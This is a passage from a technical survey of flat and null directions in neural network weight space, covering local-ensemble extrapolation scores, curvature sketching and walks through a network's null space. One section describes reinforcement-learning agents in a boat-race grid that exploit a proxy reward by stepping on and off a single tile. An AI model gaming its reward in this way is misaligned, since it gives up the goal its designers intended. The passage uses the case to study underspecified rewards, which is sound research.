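A direction with variance 0.0001 behaves almost like one with zero variance in all three columns, so the results for exact subspaces carry over to directions with small enough variance. The transition is gradual, and where it falls depends on the number of examples, the length of training and the strength of the penalty. The MNIST measurements are consistent with this, since sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly along components that were only nearly constant.

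If the training data vary slightly in a direction, instead of not at all, longer training without weight decay can also worsen predictions for inputs that vary strongly in that direction. At convergence, w reaches its best-fitting value, which contains an error from noise in the targets with a standard deviation of 1/√(nσ²). For σ² = 0.0001 and 60,000 examples, this is about 0.41, more than ten times a typical initial weight of 0.036, so training can replace a small random value with a larger one. Weight decay prevents this as well.

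It is unclear whether real datasets have enough of these directions. Melamed and colleagues point out that 153 of 784 principal components hold 95% of the variance of MNIST, and that 216 of 3,072 do so for CIFAR-10. However, if CIFAR-10 pixel values have variance 1 on average, the other 2,856 components have an average variance of about 0.05, and the data would largely determine the weight along a component with that variance. The spectrum falls steeply, so many components must have far less variance than this, but the 95% figure doesn't show how many. The MNIST attack experiment doesn't answer the question either, because projecting the images onto 32 components removed all variance in the other directions.

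Data can also be low-dimensional without lying in a subspace. Points on a circle form a one-dimensional set, but they span the whole plane, so every first-layer weight receives a gradient and the argument gives no untrained direction. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, it is presumably curved. Melamed and colleagues cite experiments on realistic datasets in which small perturbations off the surface are enough to cross the class boundary. They leave open the question of when such perturbations must exist for a curved surface.

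## Local ensembles: using these directions to detect extrapolation

If flat directions affect predictions mainly on unfamiliar inputs, as in the digit classifier, one can try to detect such inputs by measuring how strongly the prediction depends on those directions. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour turned this idea into a score in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (2019). The score needs only one trained network and no label for the new input. It follows the disagreement between independently trained networks fairly well. It detects unfamiliar inputs less reliably, and the results of later versions range from almost perfect to worse than guessing.

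### How the score works

Madras and colleagues first find the m eigenvectors of the Hessian whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude. They then take g(x′), the gradient of the prediction at the new input x′ with respect to the weights, and subtract its components along those m eigenvectors. The score is the length of what remains:

E(x′) = ‖(I − UUᵀ) g(x′)‖

The columns of U are the m eigenvectors. All directions perpendicular to them form the flat subspace, so the score is the length of the gradient's component in that subspace.

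Finding the steep directions and removing them is much easier than finding the flat ones. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, but the Lanczos iteration uses only its product with one vector at a time. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, removes the components along the vectors it has already produced, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Multiplying by the Hessian stretches a vector most along the steepest directions, so the vectors soon come close to spanning those directions.

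In the two-weight example, the Hessian is diag(5, 0), and with m = 1 the eigenvector to remove is (1, 0). The gradient of the output is the input. For the input (3, 0), the projection leaves (0, 0), so the score is 0. For (3, 4), it leaves (0, 4), so the score is 4.

The score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under random steps in the flat subspace. To prove this, let Δ be a random step in weight space with mean zero and covariance εI, and let P = I − UUᵀ be the projection onto the flat subspace. The projected step PΔ has covariance P(εI)Pᵀ = εP, because P is symmetric and P² = P. To first order, it changes the prediction at x′ by g(x′)·PΔ, which has variance

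g(x′)ᵀ(εP)g(x′) = ε‖Pg(x′)‖² = εE(x′)²

The standard deviation is therefore √ε times the score. With ε = 1, this gives the variances of 0 and 16 found earlier for (3, 0) and (3, 4).

This is the "local ensemble" of the title, a set of networks near the trained one that fit the training data about equally well. The proof holds for short steps and treats every flat direction alike. Treating them alike is roughly realistic for networks trained without weight decay, because these networks keep their initial differences along flat directions. With strong weight decay, the score would overstate how much the predictions of retrained networks differ.

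### Choosing how many directions to remove

If m is too low, the supposedly flat subspace still contains directions that the data determine, and familiar inputs get high scores. If m is too high, the projection also removes flat directions, and the score fails to flag inputs whose predictions depend on them. In the two-weight example, m = 0 gives (3, 0) a score of 3, although every network that fits the data makes the same prediction for that input. With m = 2, every input scores 0.

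The eigenvalues of real networks seldom have a clear gap at which to set m, and Madras and colleagues leave a principled rule for choosing it to future work. Comparing many values of m takes little extra computation, because the first 100 of 3,000 eigenvectors are the same ones needed for m = 100. Memory is a harder limit, because each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has weights. For their largest network, with 1.37 million weights, 3,000 eigenvectors take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Madras and colleagues report that a larger m might have improved some of their results.

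### Comparison with the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which samples random weights around the trained ones, leads to a similar formula. If the Hessian has eigenvalues λⱼ and eigenvectors ξⱼ, the approximate variance of the prediction is

Σⱼ (ξⱼ·g)²/λⱼ

The squared score sums (ξⱼ·g)² over the flat directions only, without dividing by λⱼ. Madras and colleagues argue that the Laplace formula breaks down when the data leave some directions undetermined, because λⱼ is close to zero in those directions. The formula gives a direction with λ = 10⁻⁸ a hundred times the weight of one with λ = 10⁻⁶, even though the data constrain neither and the difference may be numerical noise. It is undefined when an eigenvalue is exactly zero, as in the two-weight example.

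The usual remedy is to add a positive constant α to every eigenvalue, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Multiplying the resulting variance by α gives

Σⱼ [α/(λⱼ + α)] (ξⱼ·g)²

The factor in brackets is 1 minus the direction's contribution to the effective dimensionality (with z = α), so it keeps flat directions and suppresses steep ones. For small α, the expression approaches the squared score. With α = 0.01, its square root is 0.13 for (3, 0) and 4.00 for (3, 4), compared with scores of 0 and 4. The regularised Laplace approximation therefore still works, with a gradual cut-off at λ = α instead of the sharp one at m. The user must still choose α.

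Resampling methods differ more. They estimate how much a prediction would vary if one trained the network on random resamples of its training set. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) applies one of these methods alongside local ensembles to a network that classifies phases of matter, and presents the two as answering different questions. In the two-weight example, every resample of the two training inputs has x₂ = 0, so w₂ stays at its initial 0.5 in every fit and the output on (3, 4) is always 5. Resampling therefore gives this input a variance of zero, even though its local-ensemble score is 4.

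### Does the score match the disagreement between retrained networks?

Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. For every test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 predictions with the average of the 20 networks' scores. The correlations were 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.50 for diabetes progression, 0.76 for abalone and 0.87 for wine quality. They attribute the weak result for diabetes to noisier data.

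These correlations are substantial, given that the score uses only derivatives at each trained network and the retrained networks may be far apart. But averaging over 20 networks removes much of the noise that a user with one network would face. The comparison also lacks a control that uses the length of the whole gradient, so it doesn't show how much of the correlation is specific to flat directions.

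Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, found a correlation of 0.86 in parameterised quantum circuits, which are quantum programs whose adjustable rotation angles act as weights. They trained 20 small simulated circuits to distinguish two species of iris, all of which reached 100% test accuracy.

In the sine-curve test, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on noisy values of sin 4x at points between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, then tested them from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the training data and much less in the gap between 0 and 1. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For one of the networks, removing just two eigenvectors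 gave an AUC above 0.9.

Performance was best at m = 10, and removing more directions made it worse. Each network had two hidden layers of three neurons, with 22 weights in total, so removing 10 directions left a flat subspace of 12 dimensions. The 200 training points could in principle determine all 22 weights, so the score evidently works even when the remaining directions are weakly determined rather than exactly null.

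### Detecting planted blind spots

In a harder test, Madras and colleagues added new features to the same tabular datasets. Each new feature was a weighted average of two existing ones, so the training data satisfied a linear relation. For the unfamiliar test inputs, they drew the new features independently from their usual range of values, which broke the relation without making any single feature look odd.

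This is the situation of the previous section, where training data lie in a subspace and the first-layer weights perpendicular to it stay untrained. One can therefore calculate what the score should detect. If the relation is c·x = 0, with c of length 1, and aᵢ is the input to the i-th hidden neuron, then changing that neuron's weights along c changes the output at a rate of (∂f/∂aᵢ)(c·x′). These directions are perpendicular to each other, so if they all lie in the flat subspace,

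E(x′) ≥ |c·x′| ‖∂f/∂a‖

The lower bound grows in proportion to how badly the input violates the relation, and the experiments are consistent with this. For every number of added features tested, the score outperformed three baselines that measured the distance from each test input to its nearest familiar neighbour, either in the raw features or in the network's internal activations. Moderate noise in the relation reduced the score's performance only slightly.

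In the next experiment, Madras and colleagues used photographs of celebrities. They trained one network to classify faces as male or not, using only images in which the men wore glasses and the women didn't. Half of the test images broke this link, and the task was to flag them. They trained three other networks with a different label ("attractive"), a different accessory (a hat) or both.

One version of the score uses the gradient of the prediction, as described above. The other uses the gradient of the loss, computed for each possible label, and keeps the smallest result. The table gives the AUCs for both.

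| Method | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence of the network | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Best nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Score with loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Score with prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

Madras and colleagues say their method is competitive with the best baseline in every column, but this is true only if the better version is chosen for each task after seeing the results. The prediction-gradient version, which measures sensitivity to flat directions most directly, scores well below chance in the first column.

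The loss-gradient version does better partly because it includes the network's confidence. For a two-class network that gives probability p to the first class, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 or p, depending on the label. The smaller of the two in magnitude is 1 minus the network's confidence, which is the baseline in the first row. The loss-gradient score is this baseline multiplied by the logit's sensitivity to the flat directions. Multiplying by the sensitivity improved the AUC by at most 0.032 and slightly reduced it in one case.

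The four networks were wrong on 1% to 6% of the images that kept the link and on 90% to 98% of those that broke it, so they had learned to recognise the accessory. This may explain why the task is hard for a local method. "Male" and "wears glasses" fit the training images equally well, but a network that uses the face instead of the glasses may be too far away in weight space to reach by short steps from the trained network.

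Madras and colleagues also used the loss-gradient score to choose which images to label next. They started with 20 labelled images of digits or clothing and repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring images out of 500. This reduced the error faster than choosing at random, even when the score used only ten eigenvectors. They didn't compare it with choosing the images on which the network was least confident.

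### Cheaper curvature estimates

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) proposes a related method called SCOD. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. To avoid storing this matrix, SCOD uses a technique called sketching, which multiplies each training example's contribution by random matrices and adds up the much smaller results in one pass through the data. The score is the expected KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after a random step drawn from the Laplace approximation.

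They compared it with their own implementation of local ensembles and with a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | SCOD | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | White wines | 0.966 | 0.933 | 0.870 |
| Digit 2, rotated | Other angles and digits | 0.909 | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| Runway images, clear mornings | Clouds, later hours | 0.995 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
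| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits, clothing | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.982 |

The gap on rotated digits is surprising, because both methods removed 50 directions from the gradient of the same network. Sharma and colleagues suggest that local ensembles often did worse because the Hessian was estimated from small batches, but that doesn't explain this gap, since the estimate for this dataset used all 5,000 training images. The two methods must have removed substantially different directions. This may be partly because the Hessian includes a term that depends on the network's remaining errors and the curvature of its outputs, which the Fisher matrix leaves out. Sharma and colleagues claim that this term is zero for ReLU networks, but that is true only of second derivatives with respect to a single weight. Mixed derivatives can be nonzero. For example, when w₂ and x are positive, the derivative of w₁·ReLU(w₂x)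 with respect to both w₁ and w₂ is x.

The experiment on rotated digits also includes the control that the correlations lacked. Detection improved as Sharma and colleagues removed more of the steep directions, with diminishing returns. So the gradient's length alone doesn't explain the result, and the gradient's component in the flatter directions is more informative.

SCOD was less successful on CIFAR-10, with a pre-trained network of 7 million weights. Its AUC for the whole network was above 0.9, but a baseline that used only the network's output uncertainty did better. Restricting the analysis to the last 15% of the layers improved SCOD's AUC. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because the early layers compute generic features that suit most natural images. Another possible cause is that memory limits allowed them to remove only 12 directions when analyzing the whole network, but 30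 when analyzing the last layers.

SCOD can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the classifier is very confident about them, because of the saturation discussed for the digit experiment. With two classes, the KL divergence multiplies the logit's sensitivity by √(p(1 − p)), which is only 0.01 at p = 0.9999.

### Larger networks, and a score below chance

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) reduce the memory needed for local ensembles in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. The plain Lanczos iteration only has to keep its last three vectors, but rounding errors make it produce the same eigenvector several times. The standard fix compares each new vector with all earlier ones, which requires storing them all. Miani and colleagues instead compress each vector as it appears, using a random transform that nearly preserves lengths and angles, and then remove the duplicates from the compressed vectors.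 The storage for each vector then grows only logarithmically with the number of weights.

The tests used networks with 15,000 to 200 million weights, and each method had enough memory for three full copies of the weights. Within that limit, ordinary local ensembles can remove only about three directions, while the sketched version can remove more.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Weights | Sketched score | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble |
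|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 15,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 15,000 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Clothing | Digits | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Faces | Food | 4 million | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
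| ImageNet | Eight held-out classes | 200 million | 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.80 | Not run |

A low-rank version of the Laplace approximation was within 0.03 of local ensembles on every dataset, so the choice between a sharp and a gradual cut-off mattered little here. The score detected food images among faces well but was barely better than guessing for the near shifts, CIFAR-100 and corrupted photographs. The comparison omits baselines based on the network's confidence, which did well in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

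In the first row, clothing usually scored lower than digits, even though a deep ensemble separated the two almost perfectly. A simpler version of the Laplace approximation, which treats each weight independently, also reached 0.94. Pixels that are black in every digit may explain the difference. Most of this fully connected network's weights are attached to individual pixels, and the weights on those black pixels have exactly zero curvature. The simpler method detects this weight by weight, but removing three directions out of 15,000 leaves a "flat" subspace full of directions that the data do determine, which can hide the signal from the black pixels. It is still unclear why the result is below chance instead of close to it.

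This explanation also fits the results for the larger networks, which don't have a separate weight for every pixel. On those networks, the simpler method usually did worse than local ensembles. For example, its AUC was 0.68 for distinguishing clothing from digits.

Neither version of the score produces sample networks, but *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani et al.) does, by using alternating projections to sample from the null space. A direction is null on the whole training set only if it is null on every batch, so the method projects a random step onto the null space of the first batch, then the second and so on, and repeats the cycle. In three dimensions, projecting back and forth between two planes leads to the line where they meet. If the planes are at 60 degrees, each full cycle divides the remaining error by four. The method avoids storing eigenvectors, but removing every direction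 that affects the training outputs can leave very few. A network with 15,000 weights and ten outputs, trained on 60,000 digits, has 600,000 outputs to preserve, so its null space may contain little besides symmetries and the weights on pixels that are always black.

### A flagged prediction can be correct

A high score means that moving the weights along the flat directions changes the prediction to first order, but the trained weights may still be correct. In the two-weight example, the input (3, 4) scores 4 whether w₂ is 0 or −2, even if only one of those values is correct.

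Kempkes and colleagues repeated the sine-curve test with quantum circuits. Outside the training intervals, the circuits predicted the curve much better than ordinary networks did, because circuits of this kind compute combinations of sines and cosines. When the researchers replaced the sine curve with a straight line, the circuits did much worse than the networks. The local-ensemble scores were high outside the training intervals in both cases.

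A low score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. If the true rule in the two-weight example levelled off at 2, every network that fits the training data would still output 3 on (3, 0), and the score would be 0.

In one test, high SCOD scores did correspond to large errors. The runway network, which estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, had trained only on morning images. Sharma and colleagues tested it on morning and afternoon images from a clear day, where the main visible difference in the afternoon was some added shadows. SCOD separated the images on which the network made large errors from the rest almost perfectly, about as well as a deep ensemble did.

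## Long walks through the null space of a trained network

The experiments on digits and on the Swiss roll moved the trained weights in a straight line, which eventually changes the outputs on familiar inputs too. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues avoid this in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* by taking many small steps and correcting the outputs after each one. The resulting networks nearly match the original on familiar inputs but process them very differently inside. Small memory networks found this way respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, while a vision transformer kept nearly all of its accuracy on photographs for which the walk did not constrain its outputs.

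### Flat steps and corrections

The walk starts from a trained network with weights θ₀, called the anchor, and a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set. The function-matching loss measures how far the outputs have moved from the anchor's, averaged over the probe set:

L(θ) = ½ E‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

The loss does not require labels, because its targets are the anchor's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. The loss and its gradient are both zero at the anchor. The flat directions there are the null directions on the probe set, as with any exact fit under squared error.

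Each round begins with a flat step, a short move in directions whose Hessian eigenvalues lie below a threshold. Huang and colleagues set this threshold between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. A few steps of gradient descent on L then bring the outputs back towards the anchor's. If the loss still exceeds a ceiling, the method undoes the flat step and tries a shorter one. It recomputes the Hessian along the way because the flat directions change as the weights move.

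For the earlier function w₁·ReLU(w₂x), we start at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and use x = 1 as the only probe input. A flat step to (0.9, 1.1) lowers the output from 1 to 0.99. One restoring step with a step size of 0.5 leads to (0.9055, 1.1045), where the output is 1.0001. The flat direction there has turned slightly, from (−1, 1) to (−0.9055, 1.1045). Repeating the cycle lets the walk follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1 to (0.5, 2) and beyond, whereas a straight step leaves the curve.

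One can also steer the walk to increase some quantity φ, such as the difference between the new network's internal representations and the anchor's. The gradient of φ usually has components along steep directions, so the method takes its step along

d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹∇φ

where μ is a positive constant. This multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + λ/μ), the same gradual cut-off as in the regularised Laplace approximation, with μ in place of α. Like the Lanczos iteration, the method needs only products of the Hessian with vectors.

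Tests on small networks show that the projection is essential. Without it, the steering gradient ruined the outputs within a few dozen steps, even with restoring steps. Restoring alone is a weak safeguard, since in a test with large flat steps, adding twelve restoring steps per round reduced the final task loss only from 6.6 to 3.6 times the anchor's.

The choice of loss also matters. Training ends with a small but nonzero gradient of the task loss, so a step along a flat direction can still raise that loss to first order. Huang and colleagues compared the task loss with the function-matching loss by repeatedly following the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest. After 300 steps, the task loss had risen to roughly ten times its starting value in the walk based on the task loss, but had stayed within 10% of it in the walk based on the function-matching loss.

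### Recurrent networks with a three-bit memory

The first application is to small recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. The task has three input channels, each receiving a pulse of +1 or −1 with probability 0.3 at every step. For each channel, the network must output the value of the last pulse until the next one arrives. The networks had 64 hidden units and 4,611 weights, and were trained on trials of 100 steps. They stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a hidden state that stays the same when there is no input.

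Huang and colleagues ran undirected walks and two kinds of steered walk from each of five trained networks. The undirected walks follow a random flat direction. The first kind of steered walk lowers the centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree on which inputs are similar. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match apart from scale and 0 if they are unrelated. The second kind increases the dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) distance, which is based on how the hidden states change over time.

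All 131 networks compared, including ten trained from other seeds, had an accuracy above 0.999, although many worked differently inside. For example, after an undirected walk, the fixed points had disappeared. The hidden state kept moving when there was no input, but it stayed within one of eight separate regions, and most of the movement was in directions that the output layer ignores.

The networks also differed from the anchor under conditions that training rarely or never included. The DSA-steered network's memory drifted over long delays, and the CKA-steered network recovered less well from disturbances to its hidden state. Weak pulses reduced the accuracy of the undirected and DSA-steered networks before that of the anchor. Strong pulses harmed only the undirected network. When pulses were rare, the DSA-steered network lost accuracy first.

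Training does little to prevent a slow drift because long gaps between pulses are rare. In training, the chance that a channel receives no pulse for 20 steps in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If a memory loses 2% of its strength at each step, its mean squared error under the training distribution is only about 0.005, but after 50 steps without a pulse, 36% of the signal is left.

These walks would accept such a memory, because they allowed a task loss of up to 0.01, 200 times the threshold of 0.00005 for ending training. The new networks may therefore differ slightly from the anchor on ordinary trials too. Some of the change on unfamiliar inputs could come from directions that the data determine weakly, rather than from null directions.

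The curvature measurements also suggest this. A batch of 128 trials has 38,400 outputs, far more than the 4,611 weights, so the network need not have any null directions apart from symmetries. It has 64 symmetry directions, because each hidden unit has two biases and only their sum matters. The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap. About 37% of the directions were flat by the threshold used for the steered walks, and about 96% by the looser threshold used for the undirected walks.

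Huang and colleagues gave the steered networks another 8,000 steps of ordinary training. The task loss fell but the internal differences remained, so gradient descent did not return the networks to the anchor's solution. Repeating the tests with unfamiliar pulses on the retrained networks would show whether the differences in their responses to those pulses also persist after the task loss falls.

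Another walk steered the outgoing weights of as many hidden units as possible towards zero. Deleting 53 of the 64 units then left a network with 5% of the original parameters and 100% accuracy on the task.

### A vision transformer held fixed on 512 photographs

The vision transformer, a ViT-S/16 with 22 million weights, was trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues held its logits approximately fixed on 512 images from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. This constrains 512,000 outputs and leaves at least 21.5 million null directions on those images. They steered the walk to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the anchor.

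The walk changed the weights by only 1.3% of their length and lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images whose top-ranked label is correct) by less than 1%. Yet the resulting network was less similar to the anchor, as measured by CKA, than any of seven other trained vision models were, and even less similar than a transformer with random weights.

A low CKA can exaggerate how much a network has changed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how shifting the representation of a single input brought the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, without affecting how well the classes separate. That is unlikely to explain the transformer result, because the overlap between the networks' nearest neighbours also fell, and one outlier hardly affects that measure. It also fell on images outside the probe set. General damage doesn't explain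 the result either, since random noise in the weights that lowered accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98.

A real internal change can leave a network's output the same on every input. Suppose a layer has one unit that computes a feature a and one silent unit whose outgoing weight is zero. We then change the silent unit's incoming weights so that it computes 3b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.11, but the output is unchanged on every input, including white noise. We therefore can't infer how the transformer behaves on unfamiliar images from the size of its internal change.

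Huang and colleagues tested that behaviour on ordinary ImageNet images, a newly collected version called ImageNet-V2, and two shifted sets, one of artistic renditions and one of sketches. The CKA-steered networks were slightly less accurate than the anchor on all four. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same images, with an agreement score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The share of images with the same top prediction was lower on renditions and sketches than on ordinary ImageNet images.

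For comparison, the researchers repeated the last stage of the anchor's training with other random seeds. The CKA-steered networks generally agreed with the anchor better than these retrained networks did, and otherwise about as well. Networks from walks steered by nearest neighbours agreed with the anchor less than the retrained networks did on all four sets. They kept about 85% of the anchor's top predictions on ordinary ImageNet images and about 60% on sketches.

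Holding the full logits fixed was important. In a separate experiment on 512 labelled ImageNet images, the researchers steered three walks in the same way and held a different quantity fixed in each:

| Quantity held fixed | Number of constraints | Same top prediction at CKA 0.8 | At CKA 0.6 | At CKA 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
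| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

These percentages are for the probe images. With the average loss held fixed, the network already gave about a sixth of them a different label at a CKA of 0.8. Both walks based on the loss also reduced accuracy on other ImageNet images far more than the walk based on the logits did.

Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. In another walk, Huang and colleagues steered the same transformer towards the representations of a larger one, ViT-B, and raised the average CKA between the two from 0.78 to 0.96. On 5,000 ImageNet images outside the probe set, accuracy fell by just over one percentage point, but about one prediction in ten changed.

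Measurements that rely on internal representations can change even more. Brain-Score rates a vision model by how well its features predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Steering one leading model's score up or down gave values from 0.618 to 0.719 while preserving at least 94% of the model's top predictions. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.074 spread across seven architectures, though it shrank to 0.039 on recording sites and images not used for the steering.

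### Comparing the memory networks with the transformer

The memory results suggest that null or nearly null directions control behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, while the transformer results suggest that keeping the outputs fixed on a few hundred images preserves most of the behaviour on others. The two sets of tests differ in how unfamiliar the inputs were. The memory tests used long delays and unusual pulse sizes, where the training trials don't constrain the network's behaviour. Most of the transformer's test images were photographs, like the probe images. Ordinary ImageNet images are in-distribution for the network, even though the walk didn't constrain its outputs on them. Agreement was lower on sketches, which are further from the probe set. Huang and colleagues did not test white noise or inverted colours, the inputs that exposed the bulk in the digit classifier.

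The transformer's weights also moved by only 1.3%, far less than the step of half the weight length in the Swiss-roll experiment. A random step of 1.3% might have done little harm too. In the walks steered by nearest neighbours, random noise had to move the weights about five times as far as the walk to reduce accuracy by the same amount. Over a given distance, the walk therefore harmed accuracy outside the probe set more than random noise did. The remarkable result is how much the transformer's representations changed over such a short distance.

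The number of null directions doesn't explain the contrast. The transformer had at least 21.5 million null directions on its probe set, but its behaviour carried over better than that of networks with a few thousand weights. Enlarging the probe set preserved accuracy on other images better, as one would expect if each added image constrains directions that matter for similar ones. In a separate experiment with 75 convolutional networks, Huang and colleagues found that the share of nearly flat directions is larger in wider networks and smaller for tasks with more classes.

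Steering searches for extreme cases, so the steered networks show what is possible near a trained network, not what ordinary training produces. In the memory task, the ten networks from other seeds had representations close to the anchor's, while the steered walks reached representations much further away. The undirected walks produced representations that differed from the anchor's about as much as those of independently trained networks do, but the walks still changed how the network responded to weak and strong pulses. The tests with unusual pulses covered only the anchor and the networks at the ends of walks, so one can't compare these changes with the normal variation between seeds.

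### Agents that keep their reward

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to reinforcement learning agents, but held the expected reward fixed instead of the outputs. They estimated this reward with a single average over recorded actions and steered the walk towards different actions. These walks change the outputs on familiar inputs by design, so the directions they follow preserve the expected reward but are not null in the sense used so far.

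In one task, a simulated fly has to find the source of an odour carried by the wind. The original agent, trained in constant wind, flew straight upwind into the plume. The new agent followed the plume's edge and swept from side to side less often. Huang and colleagues tested both from 240 starting conditions in each of several environments. The original failed every time when the odour was thinned to a tenth of its usual density and every time when the wind was noisy, while the new agent sometimes reached the source in both environments. When the wind turned by 45 degrees partway through, the new agent's success rate was more than twice the original's.

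This is clear evidence that agents with similar rewards in training can behave very differently under new conditions. But it comes from a walk around one trained agent, and the steering does not favour robustness, so another walk might make an agent worse. The reward under training conditions also rose early in the walk, so part of the improvement may have occurred because the original agent could still get better at its task. By step 20, performance had collapsed in every environment, including the training one.

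A control experiment with a simulated four-legged robot shows that the choice of direction matters. The walk changed the robot's gait but not its reward. Random weight changes, scaled to alter the actions by the same amount, reduced the reward by more than half.

The boat-race experiment instead tests whether the method can expose a badly designed reward. The agent moves around a square track on a small grid. It receives +3 whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction and −1 for every move. This proxy reward is meant to encourage laps, but an agent can also collect it by stepping on and off the same tile. A lap of eight tiles earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, and stepping on and off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves, so both strategies average half a point per move.

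Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on the true goal, clockwise progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. (Agents trained on the proxy find the exploit by themselves.) The walks then changed the agents' actions as much as possible while preserving the proxy reward. The three agents whose actions changed most exploited a single tile and made no progress. Their actions on an ordinary track had changed completely, so the result is evidence that the reward is underspecified, but it doesn't show whether null directions affect unfamiliar inputs.

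### Low-loss paths between networks that use different cues

Earlier work instead started with two networks that rely on different features and looked for a path between them. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on images without boxes did not. Moving the boxes to random positions sharply reduced the first network's accuracy and left the second's unchanged.

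They then looked for a curve between the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

and chose the middle point θ₁₂ by training it to keep the loss low along the curve. Such curves were easy to find. On the straight line between the networks, by contrast, the loss rose to a barrier, even after the researchers reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's. They also prove, from earlier theorems, that a sufficiently overparameterised network always has some continuous low-loss path between two such solutions.

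One can therefore change which feature a network uses, and how it responds to misplaced boxes, along a path where the loss stays low. But the outputs can still change along such a path, and many of the transformer's predictions did change when only the loss was held fixed. These paths are therefore weaker evidence about null directions than walks that hold the outputs fixed.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must respond differently to some change in the input if no straight low-loss line joins them, after allowing for symmetries. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes the conjecture as the claim that only networks with similar mechanisms can be linearly connected. That is the converse, and it is false in the two-weight example, where the networks with w₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2 lie on a straight line of zero loss but give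 outputs of opposite sign on (3, 4). Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind in linear models. Adilova and colleagues also cite Yunis and others, who found that networks within a linearly connected region can be functionally dissimilar.

Adilova and colleagues use "null space" to mean all directions perpendicular to the weights saved while training two networks. This space contains nearly every direction in weight space, including steep ones. They report that random steps in it raise the test loss considerably, which doesn't contradict the results so far, because those concern null directions as defined here.

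Lubana and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks that relied on boxes, using 2,500 images without them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks often still relied on boxes. Their alternative method adds two terms to the training loss. The first creates a loss barrier on the straight line between the fine-tuned network and the original, and the second brings the internal representations of images with and without boxes closer together. The table gives the accuracies when 60% of the original training images had boxes.

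| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

On images without boxes, the two networks' accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, so testing on such images would barely reveal the 50-point gap that appears when boxes are in random positions. However, the networks are similar only in accuracy, so the difference between their parameters need not lie along null directions.

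## Fine-tuned and retrained networks that match on the test set

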